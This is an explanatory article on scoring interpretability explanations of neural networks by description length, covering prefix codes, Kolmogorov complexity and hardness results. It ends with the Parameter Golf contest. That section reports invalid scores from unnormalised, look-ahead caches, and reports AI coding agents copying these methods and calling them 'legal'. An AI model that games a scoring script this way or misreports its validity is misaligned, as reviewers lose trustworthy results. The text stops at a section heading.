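# Checking compression claims about neural networks, and how far the score depends on the code

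## What does a compression claim say about a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through small corrections over many examples, so nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to get from input to output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method from the weights and from the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes. Their explanation may be a diagram, a short program or a paragraph of English, and it is hard to say which of two explanations is better. One proposal is to compare them by length. If an explanation captures some regularity in the network, someone can use it to describe the network's behaviour in fewer bits than a plain record of that behaviour would take.

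The idea comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle in statistics, which Jorma Rissanen began developing in 1978. Its premise, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, is that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data, so a learner who can compress more has learned more.

In a compression claim, the explainer is the person or AI system that submits a description and claims a length for it. The checker is a trusted procedure that decodes the submission, compares the result with the data and counts the bits. The data could be the network's outputs on some list of inputs, its activations or its weights, and a claim that doesn't specify which is of little use. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that most interpretability methods look for short descriptions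 but differ in what they describe. Some methods shorten the description of the activations on each input, while theirs shortens the description of the weights that matter on each input. They ultimately want to shorten the description of the computation, and they call their present target a proxy for it.

Suppose we train a small network to add two digits modulo 10, which means keeping only the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 8 should give 5. The data are the 100 digits the network returns for the 100 possible input pairs, listed in a fixed order of the inputs and including any mistakes. How many bits does it take to describe these digits?

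### Codes and prefix codes

A code is a rule that assigns bit strings to objects so that each string determines its object. The decoder is the program that turns a description back into the data, and the description length is the number of bits in that description. This length is meaningful only under a stated code, because a code can be designed to give any object the one-bit name "1".

A description usually consists of several items, and the decoder has to find where each one ends. A comma can't mark the boundary, because it would be a third symbol beside 0 and 1. The usual solution is a prefix code, in which no codeword begins another. Grünwald gives an example with three objects, where a = 0, b = 10 and c = 11. The decoder can split 01011 in only one way, as a, b, c. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, each codeword would still name a single object, but 010 could be either a followed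 by b or c followed by a.

Short codewords are scarce. Once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword may start with 0, and half of all long bit strings do. A codeword of two bits rules out a quarter of them, and in general a codeword of L bits uses up 2^(−L) of the room. The Kraft inequality is the condition that these shares, summed over all codewords, come to at most one:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

In the example, ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, which is the limit, so no codeword can be shortened without lengthening another. Lengths of 1, 1 and 2 would give 1¼, so no prefix code has them. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) notes that the converse also holds, so any lengths that satisfy the condition are the lengths of some prefix code. The condition depends only on the lengths, so the ambiguous code with c = 01, whose lengths are also 1, 2 and 2, satisfies it too. This shows only that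 some prefix code has the same lengths.

### From probabilities to lengths

Shares that add up to at most one can be treated as probabilities. For any distribution p, there is a prefix code that gives each object x a string of length −log2 p(x), rounded up to a whole bit. Any prefix code also yields weights 2^(−L), where L is the length of an object's string, that sum to at most one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) calls codes and distributions "interchangeable up to integer rounding". Probable objects get short strings, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Using a code this way does not require believing that chance produced the data, but if the data do come from p, no other code is shorter on average.

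When M objects are equally probable, specifying one takes log2 M bits, so a decimal digit takes log2 10, or about 3.32 bits. If each digit had its own codeword with a whole number of bits, it would need four bits, or 400 for the network's 100 answers. The explainer instead encodes the entire table of answers as one of 10^100 possible tables, which takes 333 bits because the rounding happens only once. Even that rounding is usually ignored, so the lookup table is counted as 100 × log2 10, or about 332 bits.

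With equal probabilities, the codeword is just a binary number. With unequal probabilities, a codebook could need 10^100 entries, too many to write out, so arithmetic coding computes the codeword from the probabilities as it goes along. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) works through an example with an alphabet of three letters, A, I and X, and the message AIXI. The coder first divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities of the first letter. A has probability 0.45 and gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. Since the message starts with A, the coder then divides that interval by the probabilities of the second letter given an A, and I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, the remaining interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341. To produce the codeword, the coder goes back to the full interval and keeps halving it, writing 0 when it keeps the lower half and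 1 when it keeps the upper, until what remains lies wholly inside the message's interval. The resulting codeword, 0101010, is seven bits long.

The width of the final interval, 0.019, is the probability that the model gives to the whole message, so the ideal length is −log2 0.019, or about 5.7 bits. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) puts the overhead above the ideal length at about two bits for the whole message, however long it is. Huffman coding, an older method with a separate codeword for every symbol, can lose up to one bit per symbol. Limited numerical precision adds on the order of N × 2^(−β) bits for N symbols and β-bit numbers, according to *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024). For a million symbols and 32-bit numbers, that is a tiny fraction of a bit. A working program can therefore very nearly reach a length of −log2 p bits, where p is the message's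 probability under the model, provided the decoder has the same model.

### Two-part codes

The lookup table doesn't use the fact that the network adds. To use it, the explainer needs a two-part code, which first states a model and then the data given that model. Grünwald writes the total length as L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis and D is the data, and illustrates it with curves through a set of points. A straight line takes few bits to state but misses many points, and the second part has to correct the misses. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points misses none, but stating the coefficients uses up the bits saved on corrections. The smallest total usually lies between these extremes.

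Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, describe the same arrangement as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the inputs, and Alice wants to send the labels. She first sends a model h and then the labels Y, encoded with the probabilities that the model assigns to them given the inputs X, at a total cost of

−log2 α(h) − log2 p(Y | X; h)

where α is a distribution over models on which the two agreed beforehand. In their case the neural network is the model, and it compresses labels from the world. A compression claim about a network moves everything up one level: the network's own behaviour is the data, and the explanation is the model.

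For the adding network, the obvious model is the rule "add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum". Suppose this rule takes 40 bits to write as a program, and the network departs from it on three of the 100 pairs, perhaps by answering 6 for 7 + 8. The explanation has to reproduce these mistakes because the data are the network's actual outputs. For each exception, it takes log2 100 bits to specify the pair and log2 9 bits to specify which of the nine other digits the network returns, or about 9.8 bits in total. The decoder also needs to know how many exceptions to read, a number from 0 to 100.

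| Part of the description | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | assumed | 40 |
| Number of exceptions | log2 101 | 6.7 |
| Three exceptions | 3 × (log2 100 + log2 9) | 29.4 |
| Total | | about 76 |

The checker runs the rule on all 100 pairs, overwrites the three exceptions, compares the result with the network's outputs and counts the bits. If everything matches, the network's answers have a description of about 76 bits in this code, compared with 332 for the table. This is an upper bound, since a shorter description may exist. One does exist here, because the order in which the three exceptions are listed carries no information, and a code for unordered sets would save log2 6, or about 2.6 bits. The table becomes the shorter description only when the rule has at least 30 exceptions.

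A saving of 256 bits is hard to get by luck. There are about 2^332 possible tables, but at most 2^76 codewords of 76 bits or fewer. If the network's answers were random digits, the chance of a description this short would be at most about 2^(−256). This holds for any code, as long as its author chose it before seeing the data. Grünwald makes the same point about coin tosses, where the probability of compressing a random sequence by more than 20 bits is below one in a million, whatever the code. So a checked claim of this size establishes that the network's answers have structure and that the description uses it.

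### What the 76 bits take for granted

The 40-bit length of the rule depends on the language used to write it. The rule is a single instruction in a language that has an instruction for addition modulo 10, but in a language with only logical operations on bits, the explainer has to build addition first, which makes the program longer. The reference language is the fixed programming language or machine in which we measure description lengths.

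The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program in a reference language that prints the data and then halts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a fixed universal machine, one that can simulate any other, and for self-delimiting programs, which mark their own end and so form a prefix code. A string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be little more than a print command containing the whole string. Changing the reference language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the data, though that constant may not be small compared with 76 bits.

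A network of this kind typically computes ten scores, one for each digit, and returns the digit with the highest score. Counting three exceptions also assumes that only the top digit matters. If the explainer had to reproduce the scores, the rule alone would get none of the 100 cases fully right, and the description would have to supply a thousand numbers. If the checker instead allowed up to five wrong digits, the explainer could stop after the first 40 bits. An error model specifies which mismatches between explanation and network a description may leave uncorrected, and how many bits it takes to correct the others.

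### Why anyone would score explanations this way

The main reason to score explanations by description length is that it penalises a lookup table, which reproduces every answer but gives no insight into how the network adds. A score for accuracy alone would give the table full marks, whereas description length counts the bits needed for each entry. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use the same argument against explanations of activations that memorise the dataset, such as sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features) with one feature for every case. Description length also measures complexity and error in the same unit, so nobody has to decide separately how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated rule. In the adding network, a clause that handles two exceptions saves 19.6 bits, so including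 it shortens the total description if the clause takes 15 bits but not if it takes 25.

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies similar bookkeeping to a small logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the 256 possible inputs leave 256 bits of surprise. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four on random inputs, adds one bit for the observation but reduces the total to about 107. Noting that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits for the whole pattern and leaves no further surprise. ARC accepts a lookup table as good enough if a network has simply memorised some facts and no explanation has a lower total.

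Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also split the score into the length of the explanation and the amount of correction it needs to match the model, but they prefer not to add the two. Because a network, unlike a noisy set of measurements, can be inspected in full, they prefer to fix a tolerance for error first and then look for the simplest explanation within it. They concede that how complex an explanation is for a human reader depends on that reader's goals, prior knowledge and computing capacity, and for their calculations they substitute a measure based on the model's structure.

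## Why is a short description easy to check and hard to find?

The checker can accept the 76-bit description of the adding network without knowing how anyone found it. Decoding the submission, comparing 100 digits and counting the bits takes a fraction of a second. For a larger claim, the checker runs the decoder once and goes through the data once. If it produces the outputs itself, it also runs the network once per input. The check doesn't depend on how long the explainer searched or whether the explainer is honest.

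The checker rejects a submission if a single digit differs from the network's output, though a corrected version may be almost as short. Acceptance establishes only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, which may be far shorter. Suppose a network returns the first 100,000 decimals of π. An explainer who doesn't recognise them may submit a lookup table of about 332,000 bits. The checker will accept this as a correct upper bound, even though a program that computes π would need only a tiny fraction of that length.

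### How much luck can achieve

Random digits would almost never compress to 76 bits, and the same argument gives a bound for a saving of any size. Suppose the data are a string of n bits, and someone has fixed a prefix code before seeing them. A codeword of at most n − k bits uses up at least 2^(−(n−k)) of the room in the Kraft inequality. The shares add up to at most one, so the code has at most 2^(n−k) codewords that short. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, the fraction that the code can describe in n − k bits or fewer is at most

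2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^(−k)

When k = 20, at most one string in 1,048,576 can be shortened by k bits, which is the source of Grünwald's figure of one in a million for coin tosses. The length of the data, n, doesn't matter: saving 20 bits on a thousand is as unlikely as saving 20 on a billion. Without the prefix condition, there are 2^(n−k+1) − 1 bit strings of length n − k or less, which almost doubles the bound and so weakens the evidence by one bit.

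The proof assumes that the explainer chose the code before seeing the data. If the explainer instead tries a thousand codes on random data and reports the best result, the probability of a 20-bit saving can rise to about one in a thousand. About ten of the 20 bits then only offset the advantage of choosing among a thousand codes.

### Why no check can certify the minimum

To show that 76 bits is the minimum for the adding network, the checker could try every shorter bit string. There are 2^76 − 1 of them, about 7.6 × 10^22, so at a billion per second the search would take about 2.4 million years. A second obstacle is that, in a general programming language, some of these strings are programs that never halt. A search can handle them by running all the programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and reporting each new shortest one that prints the data. The reported length will eventually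 reach K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of the data x, but the checker cannot tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running.

No method can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, for every string x. Suppose some program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. If the search program has, say, 50,000 bits, it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K is longer than a million bits, a larger threshold gives the same contradiction, because even a threshold of a billion takes only about 30 bits to write down.

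Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, from the early 1970s, limits our ability to prove that a description of a particular string is the shortest possible. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply mechanically. If such a system proves only true statements about program lengths, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

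The proof again uses a search program, this time one that lists all the proofs in the system until it finds a proof that K(x) > L for some x, and then prints that x. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits apart from the number L. If L is about that size, it has 14 binary digits, and writing each digit twice and adding a two-bit end mark takes 30 bits. Set L = 10,030, the length of the whole program. If the search succeeded, this program would print a string that the system had proved no program of 10,030 bits or fewer can print. The system would have proved something false, so the search never succeeds.

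By the counting bound, a million coin tosses have a more than 99.9999% chance of having a complexity above 999,980 bits. So nearly every long string is almost incompressible, yet the system cannot prove this for any of them. Chaitin's theorem does not rule out a proof that 76 bits is minimal for the adding network, because 76 may lie below L. Such a proof would still have to show that every shorter program fails to produce the network, including the programs that run forever.

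### Descriptions that have to decode in time

A time limit on the decoder removes the halting problem. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define the time-bounded complexity K^t(x) as the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. K^t(x) is computable because an algorithm can run every program of a given length for t steps and then stop. The remaining question is whether any method is much faster than trying every program.

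Computer scientists call this problem MINKT. Given a string x, a length s and a time limit t, the task is to decide whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. If such a program exists, it serves as evidence for a yes-answer, because a checker can run it for t steps and see whether it prints x. MINKT therefore belongs to NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. (The input contains t as a row of t ones, so t steps count as polynomial.) P is the class of problems that an algorithm can also solve in polynomial time.

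Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, illustrates the gap with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a checker needs to look up only 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon. If P did equal NP, finding a short description that runs within a given time limit would take polynomial time, as checking one does. So every known result on the hardness of finding them rests on an unproved assumption, and a proof that MINKT lies outside P would also prove that P differs from NP.

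### How hard the search is

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Goldberg and colleagues report that nobody has shown that MINKT is NP-hard. A problem closer to the explainer's task is to decide, given a list of labeled examples, whether a short, fast program reproduces all the labels. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions, which are translations between problems that may use random bits. A fast algorithm for it would therefore give fast randomized algorithms for all of NP.

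The theorem also covers approximate answers. It shows that two kinds of input are NP-hard to tell apart. In the first kind, a program of s bits gets every label right. In the second, no program of length s × n^ε gets noticeably more than half of the labels right, even with unlimited running time. Here n is the length of an example, and ε shrinks slowly as n grows. The short program in the first kind computes a linear function, which adds up some of the bits of an example and keeps the last binary digit of the sum. Standard linear algebra quickly finds a linear rule that fits the examples, but Hirahara points out that the hard part is deciding whether such a rule has a short program. Similarly, someone explaining a network may have a rule that reproduces every output and still be unable to tell whether the rule can be compressed.

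NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, and typical ones could be easier. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average". This means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm fails to compute K^t on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings, once n is large enough. Secure private-key encryption and digital signatures exist only if one-way functions do. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit of at least (1 + ε)n steps, for any constant ε > 0, and also for finding the shortest program itself.

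One half of the proof turns decoding into a candidate one-way function. The function takes a length ℓ and a long bit string, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ and the program's output. Computing the function means decoding a description, and inverting it means finding a program of length ℓ that prints a given string. Anyone who could invert it could also compute K^t for most strings by trying every ℓ and keeping the smallest that works.

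The other half uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from random bits. The seed and the generator's program together give a short description of the output, whereas a truly random string almost never has one. An algorithm that computed K^t for every string would therefore tell the two apart and break the generator. An algorithm that is right only for most strings might fail on the generator's outputs, because they are rare. Liu and Pass built a generator that adds only on the order of log n bits to its seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness, which makes its outputs common enough that such an algorithm must get many of them right.

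These results are about random strings, and for most of those a trivial estimate of the complexity is close. The counting bound implies that an algorithm that always outputs "n bits" is within d × log2 n bits of the truth for all but about one string in n^d. Liu and Pass showed that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm does much better than that. But a trained network's outputs are far from random, and the theorem doesn't settle whether they are among the hard cases. Under the same assumption, it does show that no efficient explainer can find every short description from outputs alone. If a network reproduced a generator's output, the explainer would have to look for the seed in the weights.

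In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima allow the program to get some labels wrong, as the addition rule does on three pairs. They proved that the minimum description length of such programs is hard to approximate on average if and only if some NP problems are hard on average.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some work on finding short descriptions assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than the assumption that P differs from NP. ETH was the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of them an OR of three variables or their negations. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*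 (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial times 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), which is eventually smaller than 2^(cn) for any fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Now that ETH has been refuted, a theorem of the form "if ETH holds, this problem is hard" is still true but gives no reason to think that the problem is hard, although, as Fortnow points out, it may be. One such theorem concerns circuits. A small circuit that computes a function is a short description of the function's truth table, the full list of its values. Ilango's *Constant Depth Formula and Partial Function Versions of MCSP are Hard* (2020) studied partial truth tables, in which some entries are blank and the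 circuit may return anything there. It showed that, under ETH, finding the size of the smallest circuit for a table with N entries takes more than polynomial time. The paper also proves a theorem about formulas with a fixed number of layers that does not need ETH. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), on circuits without negation, appeared three months before the refutation.

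| Task | Result | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute K^t for random strings | Liu and Pass | One-way functions exist | Unaffected |
| Find a short program for labelled examples | Hirahara | No fast randomized algorithms for NP | Unaffected |
| Find the smallest formula with a fixed number of layers | Ilango | No quasipolynomial randomized algorithms for NP | Unaffected |
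| Find the smallest circuit for a partial truth table | Ilango | ETH | Loses its support, but Hirahara has a proof without ETH |
| Find the smallest formula for a full truth table | Ilango, in a 2021 paper | ETH | Loses its support |
| Find the smallest circuit without negation | *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* | ETH | Loses its support |

Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the running time of the new algorithm. For partial truth tables, the refutation removes only Ilango's specific estimate of the running time, because Hirahara's paper shows that this problem is NP-hard too, again under randomized reductions. Earlier work cited by Ilango had already shown that the problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) when the input lists only the filled-in entries, the format closest to a list of a network's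 inputs and outputs.

The refutation doesn't help an explainer in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### How well language models find short programs

The theorems leave room for good results in practice, because an explainer only needs a description short enough to be informative, not the shortest one, and the data may have obvious patterns. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, measured how well language models find short descriptions. They gave a model a sequence of numbers and asked for the shortest program that prints it, then ran the program and compared its output with the sequence. A correct program scored its compressed length, and a wrong one scored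 the full length of the raw sequence. Both scores included one extra bit to record which case applied. A model therefore gained nothing by submitting a short program that didn't work.

One of their examples is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits, made of several simpler sequences, such as numbers that increase in steps of three. The standard compressor gzip, which looks for repetitions, doesn't shorten it. A language model that predicts each number from the previous ones, combined with arithmetic coding, needs 416 bits, not counting the model itself, which the decoder would also need. A program in a small language made for the test takes 320 bits, including 181 for a list of numbers that the program copies out.

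Models often wrote programs that failed to reproduce the sequence they were given. On natural data (128-byte pieces of audio, text and DNA), Llama-3.1-405B failed 78% of the time and GPT-4o 40%. On synthetic sequences with clear patterns, Llama failed about 66% of the time, and Yoran and colleagues give both 45% and 55% for GPT-4o. Some programs were too simple and printed something else, while others repeated the sequence in a complicated way and saved nothing. Yoran and colleagues also trained small models of 1.5 billion parameters on up to a million pairs of programs and sequences. These beat the much larger prompted models by more than 40% on synthetic data but did poorly on real data, where nobody knows the best programs to train on.

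GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 are from 2024, and models have become much better at programming since then, so these failure rates are a poor guide to what an AI explainer could find now. The same checking procedure applies to stronger models.

### Where checking is expensive

A short description is easy to check only if its decoder is fast. For example, some 1,000-bit strings can't be printed within a million steps by any program shorter than 900 bits, because there are 2^1000 strings and fewer than 2^900 such programs. "The first of these strings" is a short description of one of them, and a program that finds the string from this definition may need only a few hundred bits. But that program has to run almost 2^900 others for up to a million steps each, so checking its output would take far too long.

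One remedy is to charge for time. Leonid Levin's measure Kt, which Goldberg and colleagues also define, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min (|M| + ⌈log2 t⌉)

where the minimum is over programs M that output x within t steps. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit, so a decoder that runs for a trillion steps pays 40 bits. The slow decoder in the example would pay around 920 bits for its time, which cancels the saving.

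A decoder may also never halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. A checker without a time limit may wait forever for the output of an invalid submission. A checker with a limit of t steps always finishes, but it may reject a decoder that would have printed the right data if given more time. An accepted length is still an upper bound on both K and K^t.

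The check also takes a lot of work when the claim covers too many inputs to test. The checker can try all 100 possible inputs to the adding network, but a network that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64, which would take 584 years to cover at a billion tests per second. The checker can test a sample, but the network may behave differently on the rest, so confirming a claim about every input requires a proof.

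Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to obtain such proofs from explanations of how a network works. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) later used the same general method, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes. Researchers turn the explanation into a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only make it too low to be useful.

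The network in the experiments was a small transformer, the design behind most language models. It had a single attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input. Its task, Max-of-K, was to return the largest of K numbers. Suppose each number can take 64 values. For K = 4 there are about 17 million inputs, and running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. For K = 10 there are more than 10^18 inputs. At the opposite extreme from running every input, a proof that uses no computation can guarantee only that the accuracy is at least zero.

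Understanding the network can shorten the proof. If the explanation is that the attention layer picks out the largest number and copies it to the output, a verifier could check the 4,096 pairs of a largest number and a competitor, measuring how much more weight the network gives the larger number, instead of going through every combination of ten numbers. To cover all the combinations, it has to assume that the competitors all interfere as badly as possible at the same time. There may be no actual input that bad, so the guaranteed accuracy can be well below the real one. A shorter proof tends to give a looser bound, but a better explanation tightens the bound that a proof of a given length can give.

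Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it, and that the tightness of the bound can measure how faithful an explanation is. However, they could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about the OV circuit, the weights that determine what the attention layer copies from the position it attends to.

Gross and colleagues identified "structureless errors" as the main obstacle. These are small differences between explanation and network that follow no pattern. On real inputs such errors may largely cancel out, but a worst-case proof has to add them up as if they all pointed the same way, and the total grows with each step of the computation. Larger networks have more steps, and the experiments covered only one layer and a toy task. They suggest using heuristic guarantees about the typical case, which would avoid this accumulation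 but would no longer cover every input.

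## When is a reported number of bits not a code length?

Researchers calculate most reported code lengths without writing a compressed file. They run a predictive model over the data and add up −log2 p for every item. This sum is not a code length if an encoder and a decoder couldn't actually use the model's probabilities. If they could, an arithmetic coder would need only about two bits more than the sum, so reporting the sum does no harm.

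*Data Compression Explained*, an online reference work, gives an example that writes decimal digits in ordinary binary. The digits 0 and 1 take one bit, 2 and 3 take two, 4 to 7 take three, and 8 and 9 take four. If all ten digits are equally common, the average is 2.6 bits per digit, which seems to beat the ideal of 3.32. The book marks this code "not valid". The string 10, for example, could be a 2, or a 1 followed by a 0.

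The Kraft inequality requires the shares of the ten codewords to add up to at most one, but they add up to 2.125. Scaling them down to fit adds log2 2.125, or about 1.09 bits, to every length, which raises the average to 3.69 bits. The code appeared to save 0.7 bits per digit, but after this correction it wastes almost 0.4.

### What the decoder needs

The sum of −log2 p is the length of a decodable file only if the probabilities of all possible next items add up to at most one at every step. If they add up to 1.5, the subintervals an arithmetic coder assigns to the items don't fit into its current interval. The coder can shrink them all by a factor of 1.5, but that adds log2 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, to the item's code length.

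The decoder must also be able to compute these probabilities before it knows the next item. It can use everything it has decoded so far, and can even keep training the model on that text, because the encoder can make the same updates at the same points. A scoring program has the whole text in memory, so a programming mistake can easily let an item influence its own probability. In the worst case, every item gets probability one, and any text scores zero bits.

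A reported number of bits is a code length for a text only if the decoder can reproduce that text exactly. If a model predicts a simplified version of the text, the number is a code length for the simplified version only.

### Parameter Golf

In the spring of 2026, participants in a public contest broke all of these requirements, often without noticing. The contest was Parameter Golf, which ran from March 18 to April 30 according to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes the task. Participants had ten minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia chips for data centers, to train a small language model. The weights and the training code together formed the artifact, which could be no larger than 16 MB (16,000,000 bytes). The score was the model's performance on a fixed set of documents from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web text:

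bits per byte = (sum of −log2 p over all tokens) / (number of bytes in the text)

Tokens are the pieces of text, such as words or parts of words, that a language model predicts one at a time. Dividing the number of bits by the number of bytes makes models with different tokens comparable. In *Parameter Golf*, an analysis of the contest, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) give averages of about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. A model that treats all 256 byte values as equally likely scores 8 bits per byte.

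More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte. The best valid score was 1.0565, according to *Parameter Golf*, an account by the participant leon2k2k2k. CodeSOTA's *parameter golf*, which imported the leaderboard, gives the same figure. The best verified score in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's data was 1.058.

An evaluation script ran the model on the text and added up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned, and nobody had to produce a compressed file. OpenAI reproduced every result on the record leaderboard, but rerunning a script with an error in its scoring formula gives the same wrong number.

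The contest also started without a complete set of rules. According to leon2k2k2k, participants worked out four validity conditions in a public discussion while it was running.

| Condition | Requirement | Why a decoder needs it |
|---|---|---|
| C1, causality | A token's probability depends only on the tokens before it | The decoder doesn't have the token yet |
| C2, normalisation | The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to exactly one | Otherwise their intervals don't fit |
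| C3, score before update | The program scores a chunk of text before it trains the model on that chunk | The decoder can't train on text it hasn't decoded |
| C4, single pass | The program scores each token exactly once | A second pass could use text that the decoder gets only later |

The conditions don't require the original text to be recoverable or forbid training on it before the evaluation, and both omissions mattered before the contest ended.

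### Caches that gave too much probability to everything

In late March, some participants reported scores close to zero. RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, reported 0.1003 bits per byte, and TimPietrusky, in another submission titled *Record*, reported 0.0939. The validation text has about 151 million bytes, so 0.0939 bits per byte would mean compressing it to 1.8 MB. TimPietrusky's network alone scored about 1.124, or 21 MB.

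Both submissions combined the network with an n-gram cache, a table that counts how often each token has followed the last few tokens. If "driver" has appeared ten times and "license" came next in nine of them, the cache gives "license" a probability of 0.9 after the next "driver". The cache helps because web pages repeat themselves, and it is legitimate because a decoder can build the same table from the text it has already decoded.

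The trouble came from how the programs stored the counts. TimPietrusky's cache had about four million numbered buckets and used a hash function, which turns any input into a number, to choose the bucket for each n-gram. Different n-grams can share a bucket. With a vocabulary of 1,024, the validation text has more than 60 million tokens, so by the end the average bucket holds around 15 counts, many of them from unrelated n-grams. TimPietrusky's description lists these collisions as an advantage ("beneficial smoothing").

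Such a program computes a probability by dividing the count for the context plus the next token by the count for the context alone. It does this only for the token that actually comes next. If it did the same for the other 1,023 tokens, many of them would also land in well-filled buckets, and the probabilities could add up to far more than one. If the cache had only one bucket, for example, the two counts would always be equal, so every possible token would have probability one and any text would score zero bits.

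TimPietrusky's program also went through the text twice. On the second pass, it rescored every token with a cache built from the complete text, which a decoder doesn't have until it has finished decoding. himanalot's submission, which also used full rescoring, is listed in OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026) with a claimed score of 0.00000035, or 53 bits for the entire text. A 53-bit file can distinguish at most 2^53 texts, so the artifact would have had to contain practically all of the supposedly unseen text.

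An OpenAI reviewer rejected both RoyiRa's and TimPietrusky's submissions on the grounds that hashed caches don't renormalise the distribution correctly and look ahead to the target token. Maio dates the ban to March 27 in *Return to the Competition*, a participant's diary.

The usual signs of careful work did not reveal the problem. TimPietrusky's three training runs agreed to within 0.00004 bits per byte. RoyiRa included a six-row compliance table covering matters such as training time and artifact size, and marked every row as passed, but the table had no check that the probabilities add up to one. Idan3011 (2026) stated that the n-gram probabilities were normalised over all 1,024 tokens, and reported a score of 0.3922. When someone later divided the probabilities by their actual sum over the vocabulary, the score rose to 1.5134. The network scored 1.1478 without the cache, so the cache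 had made its predictions worse.

A decoding test would have caught all of these errors. A decoder doesn't have the next token, so it has to look up every candidate and give each one its own part of the interval. With these caches, the parts don't all fit in the interval, and shrinking them to fit makes the file much longer than the reported score.

Invalid methods also spread. The vast majority of participants mentioned using AI coding agents, and OpenAI reports that agents sometimes copied and kept developing ideas from invalid submissions with unusually strong scores. Notes accompanying code changes include two examples from March 28. One participant extended an n-gram cache from 9 to 13 tokens and cited TimPietrusky's score of 0.0939 as validation. Another, working with Claude Sonnet 4.6, adopted RoyiRa's cache for longer phrases and described it as "proven +0.1 BPB, legal". On some days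 OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, too many to inspect by hand, so it built a bot with Codex, its own coding agent, to flag submissions for human review.

### A gate that used the answer

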